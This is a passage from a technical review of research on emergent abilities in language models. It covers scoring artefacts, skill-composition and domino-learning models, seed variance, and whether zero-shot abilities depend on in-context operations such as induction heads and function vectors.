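"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored. It gave GPT-3 and related models two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When answers had four or five digits, the share of fully correct answers jumped with model size. When the same answers were scored by the number of digits that needed correcting, performance improved smoothly. The paper also used more test questions, because a small test can't reliably detect low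 accuracy. A model that is right once in a thousand tries will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten. With enough questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Of its 39 preferred measures of performance, at most five showed possible jumps. More than 92% of the jumps that other researchers had picked out by hand appeared under two measures. One gives credit only if the model's answer matches the correct answer exactly, and the other only if the model gives the right option the highest probability.

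### Jumps that survive a change of score

Wei and colleagues had already considered this objection. They scored three BIG-Bench tasks that require written answers with measures that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words or phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues weakened this evidence by showing in simulations that BLEU and one version of ROUGE also fall sharply when the error rate per token rises slightly.

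Other objections are harder to answer. Berti and colleagues dispute that the jumps disappear under the new measures, and add that the criteria for identifying a jump on BIG-Bench are debatable. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, object to one of the replacement measures, the Brier score. It adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and that option's target value (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others), so lower is better.

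Suppose each option in a set of four-option questions is correct equally often. A model that always puts all its probability on the first option has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model's probabilities depend on the question. A smooth fall from 1.5 to 0.75 therefore shows only that the model has become less overconfident. Du and colleagues argue that on four tasks where Schaeffer and colleagues reported smooth improvement, only the largest model beat guessing. That conclusion depends on their assumption about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the scores.

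They also tested their own models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. The probability the models gave to the correct option, a continuous measure, stayed at the level of guessing for a long stretch of training and then began to rise. So all-or-nothing scoring probably explains many published jumps, particularly in arithmetic, but not all. Schaeffer and colleagues also write that some emergent abilities may be genuine.

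The scoring method can't explain why induction heads formed suddenly in Reddy's networks, because the loss also dropped abruptly, and loss is a continuous measure that reflects every small improvement. For large models, though, a jump in exact-match accuracy may come only from the scoring, so the same answers need to be checked with a finer measure before we can conclude that there is a sudden change for the cascade hypothesis to explain.

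### A product of component abilities

The same arithmetic applies when a task combines different skills. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) studied this in small diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. The pictures showed a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small. Training covered only four of the eight combinations: a large red circle and the three that differ from it in one respect. The hardest test was to draw a small blue triangle, which differs from every training combination in at least two respects.

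Three classifiers judged the shape, colour and size of each picture, and the model's score was the product of the three probabilities. The score rose suddenly, although the average of the probabilities rose fairly smoothly. The product stayed low because the model was slow to learn colour. It had learned rough shapes and sizes by the fourth pass through the training data but drew nearly everything in red until the tenth. It began to produce blue in the easier new combinations at around the 20th pass, and in small triangles only at around the 40th.

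Okawa and colleagues call the smooth average deceptive, and Schaeffer and colleagues call the sudden rise in a product a mirage, but they disagree less than these words suggest. For someone who needs a small blue triangle, a small red one is no use, so the sudden rise matters more than the smooth average. But the model can produce that rise without learning anything suddenly.

To show how this might work in general, Okawa and colleagues imagine $n$ basic abilities that a model learns independently, each with probability $p$ per step. The probability that it has learned all of them by step $t$ is

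$$P(t) = \left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

They describe the resulting rise as much sharper when $n$ is large. The table shows when $P$ reaches three levels if $p = 0.1$.

| Abilities needed | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Step 1 | Step 7 | Step 22 |
| 10 | Step 15 | Step 26 | Step 43 |
| 100 | Step 36 | Step 47 | Step 65 |

The climb from 10% to 90% takes 21 steps for one ability and 28 or 29 for the others, so the others don't climb any faster. Their climb looks sharper because a long flat stretch comes first. The formula explains well why composite abilities appear late and why their rise seems short compared with the flat stretch before it.

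The idea that colour is a single ability, independent of the others, fits the experiment less well. If it were, the model should have drawn small blue triangles as soon as it could produce blue in other new combinations, but it needed about 20 more passes through the training data. Okawa and colleagues also warn against applying their results directly to large models.

The model could learn shape, size and colour independently, and the combined score would still rise late and steeply because it is the product of the three abilities. So a sudden improvement on a hard task, even one with known components, doesn't show that learning one component helped the model learn another. Researchers have to measure the components separately and compare their product with the score on the whole task.

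### Independent skills in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that knowledge and skills come in discrete chunks, called quanta, and that a network learns them in order of how often the training data require them. The network can learn each quantum suddenly, but there are many quanta and the rare ones have little effect on the average loss, so the total loss falls smoothly as a power law.

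Michaud and colleagues used language models' gradients to sort the models' behaviour into skills automatically. They tentatively found that the frequencies of these skills roughly followed the power law their theory requires. Their theory is a serious rival to the cascade hypothesis because it explains sudden individual abilities and a stable order of learning without assuming that skills depend on one another. It could also explain why Liu, Sun and colleagues found a similar order across different models, since most large collections of text presumably require the same skills at similar rates.

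Under this account, the time between learning one skill and the next grows. For example, if the frequency of skill $n$ is proportional to $n^{-2}$ and the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, a model that learns the first skill at time 1 will learn the next three at times 4, 9 and 16. A test that requires all four skills will show a jump at time 16, when the model learns the rarest one.

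Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, also argue that combinations of skills need no separate stage. They start from observed scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as model size and data increase, and use a statistical argument to relate loss to competence at basic skills. They conclude that models become competent at combinations of several skills at nearly the same scale as at the individual skills.

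If that is right, falling loss alone makes a model better at combinations of skills, and many complex abilities could improve at about the same time. On a graph, this might look much like a cascade. But the theory by design leaves out how gradient descent trains a network, so it doesn't address whether one skill speeds up another.

### Falling dominoes

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, describe a pattern that sounds much closer to Reddy's proposal. In what they call the domino effect, a network starts to learn some skills just as it finishes learning others. But their simplest example involves two unrelated tasks.

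Each task was to compute a parity, which is whether the number of 1s among certain input bits is odd or even. One task was ten times as common as the other. A two-layer network trained with Adam made rapid progress on the rare task only after it had finished learning the common one. Even so, the rare task took only about twice as long to learn, although its frequency would suggest ten times as long.

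Liu and colleagues explain this as competition between the tasks for updates. In signed gradient descent, a simplified relative of Adam, every weight moves by the same amount and the gradient determines only the direction. If the first task's gradient is much larger, it determines the direction for nearly every weight, and the second task has almost no influence. Once the network has learned the first task, that gradient shrinks and the second task's gradient determines the direction instead. With plain gradient descent, the two gradients simply add and this interference doesn't occur.

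In the extreme case, where each skill is far more common than the next, the result is a domino model, in which the network learns one skill at a time and each takes the same time $t_0$. The table compares this model with the other two patterns, with the time to learn the first skill set to 1.

| Account | Does one skill help with the next? | First four arrivals | Waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quanta, frequency $n^{-2}$ | No | 1, 4, 9, 16 | Grow |
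| Dominoes | No, but finishing one frees updates for the next | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Stay equal |
| Cascade with halving waits | Yes | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | Shrink |

Seeing one skill start as another ends isn't enough to show that the second depends on the first, because the domino model can produce the same staircase with independent skills. In simulations with less extreme differences in frequency, the staircase was clear only for the first few skills, and the later ones followed smoother curves.

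Liu and colleagues also tested a case with real dependence. A network received 32 bits and learned three parities at once:

$$y_1 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_3 \oplus x_4, \qquad y_3 = x_1 \oplus x_2 \oplus x_3 \oplus x_4$$

Here $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so $y_3$ is also $y_1 \oplus y_2$. The network began to learn $y_3$ right after it mastered $y_1$ and $y_2$. To test whether it was using them to learn $y_3$, Liu and colleagues replaced $y_3$ with the parity of four unrelated bits, $x_5$ to $x_8$. Learning then took much longer, although the new third task was just as hard on its own.

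The experiment demonstrates dependence well, with a proper control, but it doesn't show what the network reused. The network may have combined the two earlier answers, or it may have benefited mainly from having already found the right inputs. The first two tasks pick out exactly the four bits that the third one needs, out of 35,960 ways to choose four bits from 32. The experiment also has only one link and no prompt, so it can't show whether the waits shrink along a chain of in-context operations.

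### Could freed updates speed up a chain?

The competition for updates does suggest one way in which they might. In what Liu and colleagues call the resource model, let $u_i$ be the part of skill $i$ that the network still has to learn, starting at 1. For equally common skills, and ignoring wasted updates,

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{B_i\,u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

where $\eta$ is the overall speed and $B_i$ stays small until the network has learned whatever skill $i$ requires.

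In a chain of four skills, each might be able to start only when the one before is 90% complete. While the network learns the first skill, the other three still count in the sum, so the first gets only part of the updates. The last gets nearly all of them. A rough calculation from the equation shows the skills reaching 90% at about 7.8, 13.3, 16.5 and 17.4, in units of the time one skill would need alone. These times are close to the pattern with $r = 0.5$.

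The acceleration comes from a questionable assumption in the equation, that skills the network can't yet learn still use up updates. In a real network, such a skill may have almost no gradient. In Reddy's formula, for example, the slopes for attention are exactly zero until the classifier has started to learn. If we leave the blocked skills out of the sum, each skill takes the same time to learn and the chain is a staircase again. Whether a chain speeds up therefore depends on how strongly the later skills interfere before they can be learned, and nobody seems to have measured that in a language model.

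### Luck in training

Graphs of ability against model size usually show one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues argue that this can make a gradual change look abrupt, because runs that differ only in their random seed often either learn a skill or fail completely.

For example, suppose the chance of learning a skill is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four increasing model sizes. With one run at each size, there is a 54% chance that every model up to some size fails and every larger one succeeds. The graph would then show a clean jump, though the underlying chances rise evenly.

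Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds at each size. In one task, the networks were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers. Their scores formed a low cluster and a high cluster. As the networks got larger, the most common score jumped, but the average rose more smoothly. The share of successful runs and the average accuracy of those runs also rose gradually, except between two and three layers.

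Some minimum size did seem necessary. Networks with one layer never learned to add longer numbers, even when Zhao and colleagues made them wider. Some networks succeeded at three layers, or at two heads per layer when the researchers varied width instead. But the most common score jumped only at larger sizes, so someone who trained one network per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

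Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters when they used a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of each answer, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't create the clusters. Within a run, then, the difference between learning the skill and not learning it is real, but the apparent threshold in model size is partly luck.

They found something similar in language models. Training hundreds of these from scratch would have taken too much compute, so they took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, the smaller models split into one group near 0% accuracy and another at about 25% or above. The larger models all scored around 25% or better.

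Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so most of this split reflects whether a model learned to answer with one of the four letters, which is a much simpler skill than answering correctly. The 80 versions also shared nearly all their starting weights, so they aren't 80 independent training runs.

Random variation is compatible with a cascade. If later skills depend on an early one, a run that lacks the early skill should also lack the later ones, so failures on different skills should occur in the same runs. If the skills are independent, failures should be scattered across runs. Zhao and colleagues tested separate abilities in separate experiments, so their results don't distinguish between these possibilities, but the same design could.

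### Abrupt changes under smooth curves

A chain of sudden changes can also produce no visible jump. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in a task built on Reddy's. Each prompt had four labelled items, followed by a fifth to label. Three possible tasks each assigned labels to the 64 classes of items in a different way. The fifth item did not appear among the first four, so the network couldn't copy its label. It had to memorise all three sets of labels and use the four labelled items to work out which set applied.

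A network with one attention head in each of its two layers learned this in three steps.

| Phase | Accuracy | What the network used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | Only the fifth item, so it guessed among the three tasks |
| 2 | About 75% | The fifth item and the labels in the prompt, but not which item each label belonged to |
| 3 | 100% | The pairs of items and labels |

The phases are clearly distinct, each with a different attention pattern. Each also uses more of the prompt than the one before, as in a hierarchy, but the earlier strategies weren't necessary for the last one. When Minegishi and colleagues changed the data, the networks skipped phases. With very varied items, which are harder to memorise, they went straight to the third.

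In other cases, a phase may only have seemed to disappear. Minegishi and colleagues worked out how much the second strategy should help in a simplified version with two tasks, where every class has its own label. A network that ignores the prompt has two candidate labels and is right half the time. If one of the candidates appears in the prompt, it belongs to another item, so the other candidate must be right. With $K$ classes, their formula for the accuracy simplifies to

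$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{K-1}$$

The predicted accuracy of this strategy is 79% for 8 classes, 63% for 16 and 56% for 32, and networks restricted to it matched the prediction closely. With 128 classes it would be under 52%, so the step from the first phase to the second would barely show in the accuracy, even if the network still went through it.

When the network had two heads in each layer, the steps in accuracy became much less distinct. One head came to rely on the fifth item alone, while the other eventually used the pairs. The second head's attention still changed abruptly before it used the pairs, passing through a pattern like that of phase 2 around step 30,000. Language models have many heads per layer, so they may also form circuits suddenly while their performance improves smoothly.

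Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such changes without deciding in advance which skills to measure. If a network learns many things suddenly but at different times, the drops blend into a smooth curve. Their method, POLCA, tries to separate them again. It first finds directions in the space of all the network's weights along which the loss curves most sharply. It then estimates how much of each change in a token's loss came from movement along each direction:

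$$\Delta L(x) \approx \sum_b \left(b \cdot \nabla L(x)\right)\left(b \cdot \Delta\theta\right)$$

Here $x$ is a token, $b$ is one of the directions, $\nabla L(x)$ is the gradient of the token's loss and $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights between two checkpoints. The full method adds a correction for curvature. The method then groups tokens whose losses changed at similar times along the same direction.

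One test of POLCA used a three-layer transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated them by position in the answer but didn't reveal the skill of carrying a 1. In the best group from ordinary curves, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best group from POLCA. About 36% of the POLCA groups also had a sudden change after the overall loss had levelled off, while none of the groups from ordinary curves did.

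In a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, the groups corresponded to grammatical patterns. One group contained cases where the next word after the first clause of a sentence was "to" or "from". These labels are less certain than the carries because Kangaslahti and colleagues refined them by hand after looking at typical examples. They also kept only the directions and tokens for which the loss fell, which makes improvements easier to find. A sudden change along one direction is also a smaller change than the sudden appearance of a usable ability.

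Still, these results make it harder to reject a chain of skills just because a model's overall performance rises smoothly. They don't support the claim that the chain produces a jump, which requires several changes to happen close together. If a large part of a model's abilities appeared in one burst, the combined drop in loss should be visible, but the loss curves of language models are generally smooth apart from the early bump that comes mostly from copying. A burst could still occur among skills that matter for too few tokens to affect the average loss.

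### From training time to model size

Du and colleagues provide the best reason to think that a jump during training would also appear on a graph of model size. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared the models' scores on 12 tests with their training loss. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size and however long they had trained.

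On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, C-Eval and two sets of math word problems, one in English and one in Chinese), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise.

If performance depends only on the loss, all models go through the same sequence of abilities, and smaller ones stop earlier because they never reach a low enough loss. Du and colleagues express this with a standard scaling law. For a fixed amount of training data, the loss of a model with $N$ parameters is

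$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the lowest loss that any model could reach and $N_0$ and $\alpha_N$ are constants. An ability that appears at a loss of $\eta$ therefore requires a model of size

$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha_N}$$

This links the two kinds of suddenness, as Reddy's mechanism requires. But the same formula tends to spread a chain of abilities across model sizes. With made-up values of $L_\infty = 1.7$ and $\alpha_N = 0.3$, abilities that appear at losses of 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0 require models of about 10, 21 and 55 times $N_0$. Equal drops in loss require larger and larger increases in size, even on a logarithmic axis. So the abilities would have to appear at almost the same loss to look like one jump on a graph of model size.

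Daniels and colleagues later found a similar relation in their small networks. Networks of different sizes learned to continue a sequence at a loss of a little over 0.1, and to resume it from its label at about 0.065. Larger networks reached these losses after fewer training examples. In another version of the task, though, the smallest network learned to resume the sequence at a loss about 0.02 higher than the rest.

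Loss can't be the only thing that matters, however. Zhao and colleagues found that some networks learned a skill while others of the same size, trained in the same way, did not. Their average loss on ordinary text might barely differ. Du and colleagues generally had one run for each combination of size and training length, so they couldn't see this variation. Their thresholds also apply only to models with the same tokenizer and training text, because both affect the loss.

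Two details of their results count against a sudden rise in zero-shot abilities. First, scores on the four tests climbed gradually once the loss had fallen below 2.2. Second, all four were few-shot tests, with worked examples in the prompt. The four zero-shot tests, which involved choosing a likely continuation of a text or working out what a pronoun refers to, were among the tests that improved smoothly from the start. They were also easier, which may explain the difference better than the lack of examples does.

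The shared threshold is more interesting for the cascade hypothesis. Exam questions and word problems in two languages all began to improve at about the same loss, as we might expect if they depended on a common operation the models had just learned. The multiple-choice format probably doesn't explain the threshold, since the word problems don't use it and a reading test with a similar format improved smoothly. Du and colleagues attributed the threshold to the difficulty of the tests and did not look for a new mechanism inside the models. Their checkpoints were about 43 billion tokens apart, so several operations could have formed between one and the next.

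## Whether zero-shot abilities rest on in-context operations

Even if a chain of in-context operations explained the threshold that Du and colleagues found on few-shot tests, a model might not use the same operations when it has only an instruction. Studies of small networks mostly assume that it does, because they rarely test a network without examples. Researchers have examined this assumption in larger models, but nearly all their evidence is indirect.

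### Taking the examples away

Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues addressed the question in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?* (2023), which Reddy cites. According to Berti and colleagues, the study covered 22 tasks and models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon). Lu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of worked examples from that of instruction tuning, further training on instructions paired with suitable responses.

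Without examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which relied on memory, and a test of the grammar of nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that emergent abilities beyond memory and grammar depend on in-context learning. In their view, instruction tuning improves performance but doesn't produce genuine reasoning.

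The study shows that these models mostly lacked zero-shot abilities, since a model that can do a task only with examples has no zero-shot ability at that task. This removes much of what the cascade hypothesis is meant to explain. The study doesn't show that zero-shot abilities depend on in-context operations, because taking away the examples doesn't disable any of those operations. A model can still match and copy words within the question.

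Berti and colleagues object that the models were old, and point to later ones such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 96.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The objection is stronger now that those later models are old too, but a high score doesn't show which mechanisms produced it.

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether newer models still need examples. They gave instruction-tuned models problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a harder set. Every prompt asked the model to reason step by step, and some also contained worked solutions. Standard scoring software had underrated the zero-shot answers because it took the last number in the response, while the prompt asked for the answer in a box.

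After Cheng and colleagues corrected this, recent models generally did at least as well without examples as with them. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference. Examples still helped older or weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. The need for examples that Lu and colleagues observed may therefore have been a limitation of the models of that time, at least in maths.

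Examples still help with some tasks. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) reports that adding three examples increased the share of acceptable answers to simple instructions in 12 of 20 instruction-tuned models. Even a model that ignores examples may depend on in-context operations, because solving a maths problem requires it to find the numbers in the problem and reuse its own intermediate results.

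### What instruction tuning adds

In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025), three of the researchers behind the 2023 study instruction-tuned 90 models, starting from base versions of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. They compared the tuned models' zero-shot scores with the base models' few-shot scores and found a significant correlation across tasks. The tuned models failed on every task that the base models couldn't solve with examples.

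Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning extends the abilities of a base model without creating fundamentally new ones. But a correlation across tasks is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Some tasks are easier than others for almost any method, so two unrelated mechanisms could produce correlated scores. The tuned models also did better on tasks related to their tuning data, which suggests that some of the benefit came from practice on particular kinds of task.

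In a more informative experiment, Bigoulaeva and colleagues trained models to write examples of a task along with their own answer, then gave these examples to the base model. The base model's scores also correlated with those of the tuned models. So a tuned model can turn an instruction into examples that a base model can use. It might do something similar internally when it follows an instruction, but the experiment doesn't show this. Even when a model writes out examples, its own answer may not depend on them.

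### Instructions as evidence about a task

One reason to expect a shared mechanism is that an instruction and a set of examples can both tell a model which task to do. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, treat them as evidence in a single calculation. For a prompt with instruction $i$, $N$ examples and a new input $x$, the probability of task $t$ is

$$P(t \mid \text{prompt}) \propto \pi(t)\,p(i \mid t)\,p(x \mid t)\prod_{n=1}^{N}p(x_n,y_n \mid t)$$

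where $\pi(t)$ is how common the task was in training. Without examples, the product at the end disappears and the instruction has to identify the task.

Suppose a model must infer whether to name a country's capital or its largest city, and initially considers both tasks equally likely. If the instruction is ten times as likely to accompany the first task, the model gives that task a probability of 91% without any examples. If the instruction is instead ten times as likely to accompany the wrong task, and each example is three times as likely under the right one, the model needs three examples to prefer the right task. The odds for the right task are then 27 to 10, a probability of 73%.

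Tong and colleagues study instructions that never accompanied the intended task in training. For example, some speakers of Indian English use "revert" to mean "reply", while a model may know the word mainly from computer code, where it means "undo". They prove that, under certain assumptions, enough examples can outweigh such an instruction. But without examples, success depends on what the model has learned about the instruction's meaning, which is stored in its weights. In this account, even a zero-shot ability that uses the same mechanisms as few-shot learning also needs in-weights learning.

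### Recombining operations found in text

A model can also follow instructions for tasks that it never saw as a whole in training. In *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, Hahn and Goyal (2023) suggest that this flexibility might come from training on text full of reusable operations, such as naming a country's capital or making the same kind of statement about several things. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", an ideal predictor trained on such text would continue with "Cairo", because one operation repeated three times is a simpler explanation than a coincidence.

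Their main theorem limits the total number of mistakes as a prompt grows. If $e_m$ is the probability of a mistake after $m$ examples, averaged over the choice of inputs, then

$$e_0 + e_1 + \cdots + e_{n-1} = O(R_n + D)$$

Here $D$ measures how many building blocks the task requires, and $R_n$ is the extra complexity of repeating the task $n$ times. If $R_n$ grows more slowly than $n$, the average error falls towards zero as the number of examples grows.

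The theorem guarantees nothing for a prompt without examples. The term $e_0$ can't exceed 1, so a limit of 10 mistakes over 100 prompts would still allow the predictor to get the first prompt wrong every time. That prompt also contains no instruction. It would just be "Egypt", which doesn't indicate whether to name a capital, a language or a river. A natural extension is that an instruction makes a particular combination of operations more likely, but Hahn and Goyal didn't prove this.

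Hahn and Goyal tested the theory on transformers with up to 85 million parameters, trained on artificial documents generated by simple programs. The test prompts contained 2 to 14 examples. Accuracy on many tasks stayed at chance and then rose suddenly, although the training loss fell smoothly. When they removed loops from the programs, so that documents no longer repeated an operation on different objects, a 21-million-parameter model never developed in-context learning. Removing if-then-else rules did no noticeable harm.

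This is causal evidence that in-context learning depends on repetition in the training data, but not that it depends on an earlier skill. Another of their results is more relevant to zero-shot reasoning. Even the largest model couldn't apply two functions in a row if the two had never occurred in the same training document. When the prompt's examples showed the intermediate result before the answer, even the smallest model succeeded, because each step then required only one function.

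A model that reasons step by step without examples still writes intermediate results that it can use later. In-context operations may therefore be essential to zero-shot reasoning, because they act on the model's own text. This is plausible, but Hahn and Goyal's models had examples showing which steps to write.

### Different heads for instructions and examples

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, looked for shared machinery inside real models by adapting the method for finding function vectors to work with instructions. The original method shuffles the answers in a set of examples. Davidson and colleagues instead replaced the instruction with text that carried no information about the task, such as an unrelated passage or an instruction for a different task. They then looked for the attention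 heads that did most to restore the right answer.

The method worked on about 50 simple tasks, such as naming capitals. In the best models, adding an instruction's function vector to a prompt with no instruction or examples raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. So instructions, like examples, can produce a compact internal representation of a task.

But the two representations came mostly from different heads. The 20 most important heads for each representation had seven in common in both Llama 3.2 3B models (base and instruction-tuned), and four in both Llama 3.1 8B models. Even four is far more than chance would produce, since two random sets of 20 from the 8B models' 1,024 heads would share 0.4 heads on average. The results therefore suggest that the mechanisms partly overlap.

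The overlap was also lopsided, since heads identified with instructions were more useful for building function vectors from examples than heads identified with examples were for building them from instructions. Davidson and colleagues infer that instruction following uses heads with a minor role in learning from examples, while the heads most important for examples contribute less to following instructions. This is some evidence against a simple version of the zero-shot claim, in which a model follows instructions by reusing the main mechanisms it developed for examples.

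Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, as we would expect if they carried different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from a stronger intervention.

Another experiment suggests that the difference lies more in how a model recognises a task than in how it carries it out. Davidson and colleagues took instruction vectors from post-trained models (those trained further after the main text-prediction stage) and added them to the corresponding base models. In three base models, this raised zero-shot accuracy almost to the level that the same vectors produced in the post-trained models. Those base models could already do the tasks but were worse at working out from an instruction which task to do. In the Llama 3.2 models, the vectors had little effect or a slightly negative one.

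The study covered finished models and simple tasks, and a different method might find a common representation. Davidson and colleagues also leave open whether the heads involved in following instructions share anything with induction heads. Even if models processed instructions and examples in much the same way, that wouldn't connect zero-shot abilities to copying, because the Hapax experiment suggests that function-vector heads can develop with most copying suppressed.

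### Losing in-context learning while learning Basque

Changing how a model is trained can give better evidence of whether one ability depends on another. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) trained Llama 2 7B further on Basque text and measured whether it kept its ability to learn from the prompt. They trained one version only on Basque and another on a mix in which 20% of the data was English.

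A test called Copain is designed to measure in-context learning separately from knowledge of Basque. Each prompt shows a few short lists of numbers or letters, each followed by one item from the list, such as the largest number. The prompt contains no instruction, so the model has to infer the rule from these examples and apply it to a new list.

The table gives the results for several ways of training the model. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The Basque tests are multiple-choice, and guessing would score about 26%.

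| Training | Perplexity in Basque | Basque tests | Copain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23.64 | 27.4% | 44.7% |
| Basque and English | 3.35 | 34.1% | 43.4% |
| Basque only | 3.58 | 28.9% | 20.1% |
| English included for the first 10% of steps only | 3.08 | 35.1% | 42.9% |
| Basque only, with averaged weights | 2.98 | 34.9% | 42.7% |
| Basque only, with LoRA | 3.68 | 28.0% | 39.6% |

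When the model trained only on Basque, its Copain score fell almost to zero within the first few steps and recovered only partly. The Basque test score jumped by eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000 when English was included, but never rose sharply without it. Elhady and colleagues suggest that the early loss of in-context learning prevented the later ability from appearing.

The model's score on Copain initially collapsed to near zero, although choosing a random item from each list would score about 31%. This means the model had stopped giving even a plausible item from the list, which requires a much simpler use of the prompt than inferring the rule.

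The fourth and fifth rows show that including English in only the first tenth of training was enough, and so was repeatedly averaging the model's weights with their earlier values. This supports the idea of an early critical period. But both methods also kept the weights closer to their original values, which may have preserved many abilities besides in-context learning. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the cause.

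The last row is a stronger reason for doubt. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a smaller set of added weights. The model trained this way kept most of its Copain score and predicted Basque about as well as a model given ordinary training on Basque alone, yet it hardly improved on the Basque tests. Preserving in-context learning was therefore not enough for the later ability to appear. In Arabic, weight averaging gave a much higher Copain score than mixing in English (42.8% against 32.6%) but a slightly lower score on the Arabic tests.

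These results are also an exception to Du and colleagues' finding that models with the same loss have nearly the same abilities. But they provide little evidence about zero-shot abilities, because the main tests gave five worked examples, or one for reading comprehension, and damage to in-context learning would be expected to hurt performance on few-shot tests. A better experiment would use zero-shot questions and protect only particular heads during training, instead of limiting changes throughout the model.

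### Stored knowledge and later training

Some zero-shot abilities may need little more than stored knowledge, as the test on Hinduism suggests. Putting examples in the prompt also raised GPT-3's score on the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA by only about seven percentage points.

Stored knowledge is a less convincing explanation for reasoning. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues (not the group that studied multi-step questions) that compared the Pythia models' output probabilities with how often related phrases occurred together in the training text. On TriviaQA, the two were more closely related in larger models. On maths problems and translation, the relation weakened with size, so larger models depended less on familiar pairings of phrases. They may have used in-context operations instead, but this result doesn't show that they did.

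Instruction tuning can also produce zero-shot ability by teaching models what instructions mean and what kind of response to give. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) summarises work by Lin and colleagues, who found that tuning mostly changed a model's predictions of stylistic words, such as transitions, while the knowledge in its answers came from the untuned model. This fits Davidson and colleagues' finding that some base models could do a task once they had a vector identifying it.

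*Weight Patching* (2026) locates more of the change from post-training in small sets of neurons than in the weights of attention heads. On six instruction-following tasks, the heads mainly gathered and routed information, while the neurons stored and carried out the instructed behaviour. Post-training could therefore change when the model uses operations that its attention heads learned earlier. The evidence fits a largely separate mechanism for following instructions equally well.

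Later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful responses, might strengthen zero-shot abilities more directly, because the model can practise on problems without worked examples. Evidence on what it adds is limited. In the OLMo-2 7B models, Davidson and colleagues found that instruction vectors became more effective after supervised training and again after training on preferences between responses, but barely changed in the final reinforcement-learning stage. That stage may have improved other abilities, and the result may not apply to models that receive much more reinforcement learning.

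Berti and colleagues also report that Sun and Wang (2025) compared thousands of public models and found a significant difference between pretrained and post-trained models, but no significant difference between types of post-training. These comparisons measured performance, so they can't show whether any of the training relied on in-context operations.

Researchers could test the zero-shot claim more directly by giving the ordinary and Hapax models the same instruction tuning and comparing them on new tasks without examples. If the Hapax models learned to follow instructions just as quickly, zero-shot ability would probably not depend on a strong copying skill. Disabling the remaining induction heads and function-vector heads separately would then show which of them, if any, the tuned models use.

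## What a minimal network would have to show

Reddy suggested testing the cascade hypothesis on minimal networks but didn't propose a task. A suitable task needs several operations, each useful by itself and a possible step towards the next. It also helps to know how large a network must be to perform them. Chains of lookups meet both conditions.

### How many layers a lookup requires

An induction head performs a single lookup, and Elhage and colleagues found such heads only in models with at least two attention layers. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can perform the same lookup only if it is very large.

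The proof uses prompts such as "0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 0 ?". Each prompt is a series of pairs followed by a final question mark. The second symbol in each pair is a random bit, and the first is 0 in every pair except one, where it is a question mark. The right answer is the bit that followed that earlier question mark, which here is 1.

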